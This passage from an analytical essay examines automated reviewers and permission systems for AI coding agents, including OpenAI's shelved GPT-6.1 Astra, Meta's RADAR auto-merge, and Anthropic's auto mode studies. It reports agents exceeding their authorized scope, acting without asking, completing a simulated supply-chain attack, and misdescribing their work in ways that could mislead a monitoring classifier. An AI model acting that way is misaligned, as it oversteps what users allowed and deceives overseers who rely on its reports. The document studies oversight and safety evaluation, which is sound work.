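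Other tests of the same two models gave conflicting results on which is safer. OpenAI based one on the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorized target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none, Fast Company Middle East reports. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated cybersecurity work, where Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others install. The institute ran the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that some of the behaviour may reflect the model's awareness of being in a simulation. Still, a team can't use a general claim that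 a new agent is better aligned to predict what its own classifier will face.

OpenAI has adjusted its automatic reviewer to the model being reviewed at least once. A Codex release of 5 August 2026 introduced "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models", as quoted in *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026).

The next version of Astra might have needed a larger adjustment. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization or for telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become better at finishing complex tasks, but it could carry on without asking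 permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that was unsafe (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*).

If an agent like this proposed three times as many harmful actions, a classifier with the same miss rate would let through three times as many. The miss rate could also rise, because Codex's reviewer reads the agent's visible updates, so an agent that misdescribes its work to the user could also mislead the reviewer. OpenAI hasn't published tests of the reviewer with GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is unknown whether this would have happened. But OpenAI evidently didn't consider the reviewer a good enough reason to release the model. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports gains in professional work but gives no figures on whether the new model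 stays within scope.

How to retest depends on what changed. For a new classifier model, a team can run the old and new versions on the same recent actions and read only those on which they disagree, which would be 50 cases if they disagree on 0.5% of 10,000 actions. This comparison misses errors that both versions make, so the team still needs its labelled and planted cases. For a new agent, recordings of the old one aren't enough, so the team has to generate new sessions, as OpenAI did with its 54,000 simulated tasks. Apollo Research expects to repeat its attack campaigns when a developer ships a new version of a classifier or when agents become riskier. If the agent and the classifier are both due for replacement, it helps to test the old classifier on the new agent's actions first, because otherwise the team can't tell which replacement caused a change in the results.

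## When does a good record justify a wider scope?

When a classifier runs for months with few visible errors, its owners will be tempted to let it decide more. Meta ties that decision to a formal track record in RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which reviews code changes and merges low-risk ones without a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR's rules and reports what happened when Meta loosened them.

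Meta had reasons to loosen them besides RADAR's record. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth. Meanwhile, the share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell.

### How RADAR decides

Most AI-written changes have to get through four layers before they merge:

- Eligibility rules exclude whole categories, such as open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and changes from sources that nobody has vetted.
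- The Diff Risk Score, a trained model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause a production incident (a failure in Meta's live services), has to be low enough.
- A language model reads the edits. It looks for safe types of edit, such as removing dead code or adding tests, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or exposed passwords. A single warning sign sends the change to a person, and so does a confidence rating below 8 out of 10.
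- Deterministic validation checks come last. Adams and colleagues don't list them.

An approved change then waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

These layers protect less than they seem to if they miss the same problems. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) raises the question of what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. The risk score helps because Meta trained it on which past changes had caused incidents, not on another model's opinion.

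Meta expresses the score as a percentile, so a threshold at the 50th percentile lets through the safest half of changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that was better suited to ranking changes than to estimating probabilities, because its training data contained one incident-causing change for every five harmless ones, while the real share was about one in 600. A percentile avoids this problem, but it doesn't show the absolute risk. If Meta recalculates the percentiles on current changes and all changes become twice as risky, the safest half will still pass the 50th-percentile threshold and will cause twice as many incidents.

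| Source of the change | Default risk threshold | Does a model read each change? | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation with no AI | None | No | Approval of the transformation itself |
| AI-generated transformation | 20th percentile | Yes | Review of its configuration |
| RACER runbook | 20th percentile, or 50th with a strong record | Yes | 60-day track record |
| Human author | 5th percentile | Yes | Author's role, experience and on-call duties |

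Organizations inside Meta can set their own thresholds. For changes written by people, RADAR has an intermediate step in which the author merges the change immediately and a person reviews it afterwards. Only changes that meet stricter criteria skip the later review.

### Sixty days without an incident

Meta's RACER agent works from runbooks, each a stored set of instructions for one kind of change, such as removing dead code. Each runbook earns authority separately, based on its record over the past 60 days. In that time, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and merged a minimum number of changes.

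Meta puts runbooks with strong safety records on an allowlist, which moves their threshold from the 20th to the 50th percentile. It can also raise their daily limits, which range from 10 to 2,000 changes. Specific runbooks that have caused incidents go on a permanent denylist. Two runbooks could make identical edits and still be treated differently because one has a history of reverts.

Adams and colleagues don't publish the minimum number of changes, and a clean record is hard to interpret without it. In the data that Abreu and colleagues used to test the earlier score, 305 of 181,052 changes (0.17%) caused an incident. At that rate, many runbooks would have clean records by luck.

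| Changes merged in 60 days | Chance of no incidents at average risk | Chance at five times the average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 43% |
| 500 | 43% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 0.02% |
| 1,800 | 5% | Under 0.001% |

So the rule catches very risky runbooks fairly quickly, but needs about 1,800 merged changes to show that a runbook is safer than average. A runbook limited to 10 changes a day can merge only 600 in 60 days. The same arithmetic applies to the record in Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, which reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at the software company Customer.io. If the company's usual incident rate were the same as Meta's, 500 changes of average risk would have had a 43% chance of causing no incidents.

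The rule is too strict for a very busy runbook. At 2,000 changes a day, a runbook merges 120,000 in 60 days. Even if only one change in 30,000 caused an incident, about a fiftieth of the average rate, the runbook would be expected to cause four incidents in that time and would have only a 2% chance of a clean record. A limit on the incident rate, combined with a minimum volume, would treat small and large sources more evenly.

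Reverts and rejections happen more often than incidents, so they give more information in 60 days. Rejections are especially useful because a runbook has to build its first record while people still review its changes. Reviewers fix or reject some bad changes before they do harm, which lowers the incident rate. The rejection rate is therefore a better guide to how the runbook would perform without review, at least until RADAR stops sending its changes to people.

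### A fiftieth of the incidents

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. If the other changes caused incidents at the earlier rate of 0.17%, the changes RADAR reviewed would have caused about 18 incidents.

Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, but much of the gap could come from selection. RADAR picks changes that look safe, and these should cause fewer incidents than the rest no matter who reviews them. The earlier data, from before RADAR automated anything, gives an idea of the size of this effect. Human review was standard for those changes, and the best model's riskiest half contained about 270 of the 305 incidents, almost eight times as many as the 35 or so in its safest half. If skipping human review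 had doubled the safest half's incidents to 70, it would still have had only about a quarter as many as the riskiest half.

The score alone wouldn't explain a factor of fifty, but RADAR also excludes sensitive code, bars sources after incidents, and favours edits that can hardly break anything, such as formatting. Engineers undo RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes. That advantage is much smaller than the one for incidents, which fits this explanation. Perhaps RADAR's changes still contain a fair number of mistakes, but in places where a mistake rarely brings down a service.

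The published rates also divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, although it merged only 62% of them. If all the reverts and incidents came from merged changes, the result would still be good, but the revert rate per merged change would be about 54% of the rate for other changes instead of 33%, and the incident rate would be one thirty-first instead of one fiftieth.

Experts at Meta examined each incident, apparently to judge whether a human reviewer would have caught the fault, and concluded that a reviewer would have caught none of the faults. This is the paper's most direct evidence that skipping review did no harm, but it appears only in a footnote, with no explanation of how the experts decided.

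A comparison at Intercom, which makes customer-service software, has a similar selection problem. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* reports that Intercom had revert rates of 0.53% for AI-written code and 5.39% for human-written code. But agents drive over 93% of the changes in Intercom's two main codebases, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*, so people may be writing only the code they thought too difficult for an agent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the roughly 19% of changes that merge without a human reviewer. Vercel's unreviewed changes were probably also safer from the start, because authors could ask for a review.

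### Moving the threshold

At some point Meta moved RADAR's threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Adams and colleagues report an approval rate of 60.31% after the change but don't give the earlier rate. The looser threshold saved little reviewing if the earlier rate was 55%, but roughly doubled the approval rate if it was 30%.

They don't compare safety before and after either. For this question they give the same revert and incident rates as above, pooled over all 535,290 changes, so readers can't work out how many extra incidents, if any, Meta accepted for each extra approval.

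Even an accurate pooled rate could be misleading, because the looser threshold newly admits only changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles. By the cost rule, admitting them is worthwhile only if their expected harm is smaller than the cost of reviewing them. Suppose 0.002% of changes below the 25th percentile cause an incident, and 0.01% of those in the new band do. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled rate is 0.006%. That is far below 0.17%, even though the new changes are five times as risky as the old ones.

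The comparison also has no control group. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta may have added sources, changed models or revised validation rules around the same time, and that the mix of eligible changes may have shifted. They also note that engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident. They say their safety figures are not a causal estimate but still conclude that the looser threshold raised output "without degrading safety", which is more than those figures can show. Since each organization can set its own threshold, Meta could have loosened it in some organizations and compared them with the rest.

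### What would be stronger evidence?

A random audit would be the simplest improvement. Meta could hold back a random 1% of the changes that RADAR approves and send them to reviewers who don't know that RADAR approved them. At peak volume this would mean about 150 reviews a day. If reviewers would have stopped one change in 200, the audit would find about 15 such changes in 20 days. It would also continue to show how often reviewers reject changes from the busier runbooks after those runbooks no longer need review.

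Random assignment near the threshold would remove the selection effect and show how skipping review affects outcomes. For example, each change between the 45th and 55th percentiles could be randomly assigned to one of two groups: those RADAR may approve and those a person must approve.

Meta has already run randomized trials on the riskiest changes in the same review system. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 of these changes either to the usual process or to one with an extra reviewer and a warning before merging. Under the second process, authors abandoned 13% more changes, 9.56% more ended up below the high-risk threshold, and processing took only 0.45% longer. These outcomes are proxies, since Paraspatki and colleagues don't report whether the extra reviewer prevented incidents.

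A trial that measured incidents near RADAR's threshold would have to be much larger. In the safest half of the earlier data, an average of 0.04% of changes caused an incident. If that were the rate under human review, the trial would need about 59,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The two groups together would be less than a quarter of the changes RADAR has already reviewed. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling in reverts, the trial would need about 2,300 changes in each group if 1% of changes were usually reverted.

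Meta already records risk scores and incidents, so publishing incident rates by risk band should take very little work. A table with a row for every five percentiles, and separate columns for changes approved by RADAR and by people, would allow a much fairer comparison than the published ratios. It would also show whether risk rises gradually or jumps somewhere below the 50th percentile.

### Does a record carry over?

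The Diff Risk Score had a good record before RADAR, but in a different job. Meta built it for code freezes, periods such as the holiday season when engineers normally can't merge changes. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model held back only 16% of changes during the winter 2023 freeze. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze and had 52% fewer outages, although other things may have changed between the two years. Meta (2025) reports that during a sensitive period in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have stopped, with little effect on live services.

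In a freeze, the score determined when a change could merge, and peers still reviewed changes as part of the normal process. In RADAR, the score helps determine whether anyone reads the change. If the score underrates a faulty change and a reviewer catches the fault, the score's mistake doesn't appear in the freeze record. That record therefore can't show how well the score would work without reviewers, even though it covers the same kind of change.

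The ability to rank changes by risk can carry over to a new group of engineers when the job stays the same. Abreu and colleagues trained their model on one organization's changes and tested it on another's, which included 160 incidents. The 10% of changes the model ranked riskiest contained 39.4% of the incidents, close to the 42.3% in the original organization. But Meta built separate models for configuration changes, another large cause of incidents.

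A "low risk" label means little outside the company that assigned it, as a study at Amazon's Prime Video shows. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues tested models on 2,980 code changes, 149 of which (5%) had caused incidents. The best model caught 79% of the risky changes, and 93% of its flags were correct. About 1.1% of the changes it didn't flag were still risky, more than six times the average rate in Meta's data, although the two companies define incidents differently. A source also needs a much shorter record when incidents are more common. At a 5% incident rate, 60 changes without an incident are enough to show that a source is safer than average, compared with 1,800 at Meta's rate.

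Kurup and colleagues also got good results on open-source projects, but they trained a new model for those. The method therefore seems to work on other projects, but the study doesn't show that an already trained model would. They haven't tested the model on live decisions or on changes made after its training data. They intend it to flag changes for human review.

They also found that a model using only the size of a change, such as the number of lines added, caught 61% of the risky changes, and 54% of its flags were correct. A model using only the structure and complexity of the code caught 78%, and 85% of its flags were correct. A team that widens a classifier's scope by raising a limit on lines or files may therefore be relaxing the wrong limit.

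Claude Sonnet 4.5, working from a prompt and a few examples, also caught 78% of the risky changes, but only 16% of its flags were correct. Newer models may do better, but the result is still a reason to ask for separate figures for one organization inside Meta. According to Adams and colleagues, that organization effectively bypasses the risk score for automated sources and relies on the language-model reviewer. RADAR's published results pool it with the others.

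The same caution applies to agents that run commands, since months of harmless file edits are very weak evidence about deleting database records.

### Taking authority back

Meta can pause RADAR for any use case that triggers an incident. Under the 60-day rule, a runbook also loses its authority after a single incident, and the denylist can make that loss permanent. A change that RADAR can't approve goes to a human reviewer, so the work continues, but more slowly.

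A busy source can do a lot of damage before anyone notices a fault. If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, a runbook that merges 2,000 changes a day may have merged 6,000 bad ones, compared with 30 for a runbook that merges 10 a day. Daily limits should therefore depend on how quickly a team detects faults as well as on the source's record.

How much authority to withdraw depends on what caused the failure. If a runbook's instructions were wrong, barring that runbook may be enough. But if the language-model reviewer approved something it should have flagged, the same weakness affects every source that relies on it. Until the team knows the cause, it is safer to pause every source that depends on the suspect check and reread what those sources merged recently.

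A permanent ban is simple to apply, but it gives a runbook's owners a reason to dispute that the runbook caused the incident. The cause is already hard to identify when several changes merge close together. A team could instead return the runbook to human review, fix it and let it build a new record. The old record shouldn't count towards the new one, and a runbook that switches to a different AI model should also start again.

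## Does the classifier do better than the people it replaces?

A classifier's miss rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the people it replaces would miss harmful actions. A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions is worse than users who catch nearly all of them, but much better than users who click "approve" without reading.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August the figure was 97%. Users may have become less attentive, newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

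Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even attentive people would approve nearly all of them. The 97% approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show that many people approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If 10 in 10,000 prompts were for harmful actions, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Similarly, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex snapshot approved 99% of requests, which doesn't mean it reviews them poorly. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts is probably refusing many harmless commands, and the rate doesn't show whether they also refuse the harmful ones.

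Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. However, a user can reject a plan because it is a clumsy way to do the job, and there are few such reasons to reject a command that runs the tests. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands suggests that people read plans more closely, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they miss.

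Settings files are better evidence, because someone who allows almost every command in advance has stopped judging them one by one. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. If these are percentages of all users, about 48% had an almost unlimited rule, but if they are percentages of the users with rules, only about 24% of all users did. 62% had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, including a configuration that always let Codex start a second copy of itself with no checks.

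These habits become more common with experience. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. That can work when an agent slowly drifts off course, but it comes too late if a command has already deleted a database.

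In surveys, many users admit to paying little attention to permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests, allowing several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, people could be approving harmless requests with little thought while still checking the dangerous ones.

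In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

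Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). Most of the difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions. All of these answers describe what people think they do, so measuring what they miss requires showing them a command they should refuse.

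### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

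The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

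As a second check, these testers would have caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, raising the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

The table also shows a danger in having a classifier ask a person instead of blocking. If auto mode had passed its 937 blocked commands to the testers, and they had given the same answers, they would have approved 800 of them. In practice, people might do better if they saw only a few prompts, each marked as suspicious. But when Claude Code pauses auto mode after repeated blocks and goes back to asking the user, it may be relying on the less accurate judge at the riskiest point in the session.

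Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Fatigue also explains only a small part of the result. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had all stayed at that rate, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. Fewer prompts would therefore help only a little, unless people also had a better reason or opportunity to examine each one.

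### How far the tester study applies

The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had little reason to worry about a command to wipe a disk. A developer with a month of work on that disk might check the command more carefully. Some testers may also have assumed that the environment was safe, or that the vendor wanted them to finish the task. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for people working on their own projects.

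The commands were also obviously dangerous, which should have made the test easier for both people and the classifier. But the test left out the cases where a real user has the biggest advantage. If an agent proposes a force-push after being told to "clean up the PR", the user knows whether they meant to allow that, while the classifier has to infer it from the instruction. A tester working on an assigned project has much less of this private knowledge, so the study can't show how well users catch actions that merely go beyond what they meant.

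Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only ten, each shown about 105 times, auto mode could have reached 89% by blocking nine of them almost every time and always allowing the tenth. Replacing one of the ten could move the result by about ten percentage points. With 1,053 different commands, sampling error would be only about two points either way.

The study also doesn't compare how much harmless work the classifier and the testers would have blocked. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. When Wu, Chen and colleagues paired dangerous commands with closely matched harmless ones, approvers that relied on the text tended to block both or allow both, and you couldn't see this from the catch rate alone. Auto mode's published false-positive rate is low, at 0.4%, but it was measured on other actions and an earlier version.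 The study doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, either.

Anthropic, which sells the classifier, designed the comparison, paid for it and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. An independent team could repeat the study fairly cheaply, using commands that Anthropic hadn't chosen and copies of the testers' own projects in a safe environment.

Still, people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands as they did to match the classifier. Higher stakes would probably narrow that gap but not close it. The study is good evidence that auto mode stops blatant damage better than inattentive approval does, but it provides little evidence about how either handles ambiguous requests.

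### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work, where the stakes aren't artificial. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged and a model had regraded. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm (7 or more on the ten-point scale) that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

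However, users chose which mode to work in. Auto mode was still a preview then, and the people who tried it may have had more experience, or may have kept manual approval for production systems, where a mistake does more damage. Either would make auto mode look safer than it is. Auto mode may also have run longer tasks, with more opportunities for harm in each session, which would make it look less safe.

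Both percentages also cover only the sessions that the pipeline flagged. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the published rates would mean serious harm in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall. Anthropic doesn't publish how often each mode was flagged, or what triggers a flag. If attempted actions trigger a flag even when the classifier blocks them, nothing bad would have happened in many of the flagged auto mode sessions.

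It is also unclear how often people actually approved actions in the "manually approved" sessions. If a user's allow rule covers every Python command, Claude Code runs a harmful Python script without asking. Auto mode suspends such rules, so part of the gap may come from comparing a classifier with no check. The grading adds some uncertainty too, because a model did it and Anthropic doesn't report that people checked its grades. Without the number of sessions in each group, readers can't calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance. The result points the same way as the tester study, but it is much weaker evidence of cause and effect.

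### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also set their own limits in advance instead of relying on a classifier or a stream of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel, purchases and private data. All saw the same 18 actions. The assigned tasks needed 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

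One group of participants approved or refused every action. A second group received only the doubtful actions, after a model had sorted them all beforehand. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The software then applied those rules during the simulated day.

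| | Person approves each action | Model sorts, person decides doubtful ones | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Overreach actions blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Overreach prompts approved** | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| **Prompts per person, all actions** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Average time spent on decisions** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setup |

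People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went through in all three groups.

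Participants mostly used the rules to put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, a person had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. Every action involving private information in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have been a perfect rule for those actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't know when they set the rule that all of those actions would be overreach, and a permanent ban may have seemed too rigid.

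Yan's data can't show why people who had written rules approved more of what they were asked about. The rules group saw overreach prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask", so the approval rates are based on different sets of decisions. The lower blocking rate doesn't have this problem, because it counts all seven actions for everyone. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group alone, which weakened the random assignment, but the original randomized sample gave a similar result.

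The model-assisted group is more relevant to automatic classifiers. The model flagged all seven overreach actions and three of the eleven necessary ones, and people then approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking all ten flagged actions would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three necessary actions. As in the tester study, most of the protection depended on what happened after the model spotted the problem.

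But an approval in Yan's study isn't always a mistake. Someone offered $12 travel insurance may decide they want it, and their approval then authorizes the purchase. The software asked 31 participants in the rules group about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them said yes, which looks more like agreement than carelessness. Because the budget was simulated, people may also have approved spending more readily than they would with their own money. The study is therefore better evidence that "ask" is a weak limit than that people can't recognize overreach.

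### How good is a careful reviewer?

The 60% in Yan's first group is much higher than the testers' 13.6%, but the conditions differed in almost every way. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of commands. They saw only 18 descriptions, and more than a third of these described overreach. Neither study measured what a developer can catch by reading each command carefully and investigating anything unclear.

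In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) come closest, although they studied code rather than commands. They gave 36 people who knew Python a coding agent and six short tasks each. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch, and the instructions warned that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but those groups had only six and seven people.

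Participants who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. Those who missed one usually had no idea, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. So even people with a clear reason and enough time to check can miss a lot. Judging a command may be easier than finding a subtle bug, since many dangerous commands can be recognized without a line-by-line reading, but people who review commands carefully are still unlikely to be close to perfect.

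Human review also takes a lot of time. At one minute each, the 720 requests to leave the sandbox in OpenAI's snapshot would take a person 12 hours to review.

### Choosing the right comparison

For people who already run agents with the checks off, the alternative to a classifier is no check at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classed 80 of its 290 reports as cases in which users had let the agent act without asking. For these users, even a classifier that stops only 19% of harmful actions, as auto mode did in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, is better than none, as long as it doesn't lead them to hand over riskier work.

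Judging auto mode as a default requires a different comparison, because the August change mainly affected people who were still answering prompts. Users who had already set another default kept it. Suppose that some of the people answering prompts read them carefully and catch 95% of harmful actions, a generous figure, while the rest catch 13.6%, as the testers did. If auto mode catches 83%, as in Anthropic's own test of overeager actions, people would do better than auto mode on average only if more than about 85% of them were careful. If it catches 19%, people would do better if about 7% of them were careful.

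The case for the default therefore depends on the type of work as well as on how much attention people pay. It is strong when the dangers are obvious, but uncertain when harm depends on which job or branch the user meant. Even if the default were an improvement on average, it would leave some people worse off. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

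For changes to a production database, auto mode should be judged against a careful reviewer, because a team can spend ten minutes on each of a few such decisions. No published study compares the two on the same actions, so there is no good evidence for removing the person from these decisions. But a person is worth keeping only if they can see what the action will do. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to secrets or changes to production settings. An approval prompt alone shows much less, and even a reviewer who sees the full edits can miss the fault, as happened at Vercel when a person merged a change despite its HIGH label.

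## Does people's trust follow the classifier's record?

A classifier's value also depends on how its users respond to it. They may trust it too much and give an agent work that the classifier can't judge, or trust it too little and switch it off after a few false blocks. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". They write that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these alarms often occur because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

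Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. People trust a person or machine when they expect it to help them achieve their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They can rely on a classifier without fully trusting it, for example because they don't want to answer hundreds of prompts.

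Trust is appropriate when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration, a term that here describes people's trust rather than a classifier's scores. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

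Trust should also depend on the task. Auto mode missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks in Anthropic's test but 81% of harmful actions in Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, so the same level of trust isn't appropriate for both. A survey that only asks people how much they trust a classifier can't show whether their trust is appropriate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes studies that measure trust only in this way, because calibration depends on comparing trust with actual performance.

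### False alarms are easier to notice

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work while it is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one used above. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range, which it did in 40 of 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials. The students knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, d′ measures how well the students distinguished real failures from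 normal readings, and higher is better.

| Alarm | Errors in 80 trials | d′ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse than students with no alarm. They responded slowly even to real alarms, which indicates that their compliance had fallen. Their joystick control was also worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge even though this alarm never missed a failure. Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded as quickly as those with the perfect alarm.

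One explanation Dixon and colleagues suggest is that people notice false alarms more than misses, and so conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The experiment had only about eight students per group and its alarms were wrong 40% of the time, so the sizes of these effects won't carry over to coding agents. False alarms will probably still be more noticeable than misses, and the difference should be larger because developers aren't told when a classifier lets a harmful command run. In the experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show students whether they had responded correctly, and they could always check the gauge themselves. They caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone alarm missed.

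False blocks have some advantages over false alarms, though. The agent often finds another way to proceed, so the user may not notice the block. A user who loses patience can override a block or turn the classifier off, but can't ignore the block the way an operator ignores an alarm.

In experiments with AI agents, people also react to mistakes they can see. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* found that users became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. That caution may not last. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some tasks contained a visible failure and others a hidden defect. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the numbers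 are small.

Both studies concern trust in the agent. No published experiment seems to measure how trust in an action classifier changes after its own false blocks and misses.

### What a clean record shows

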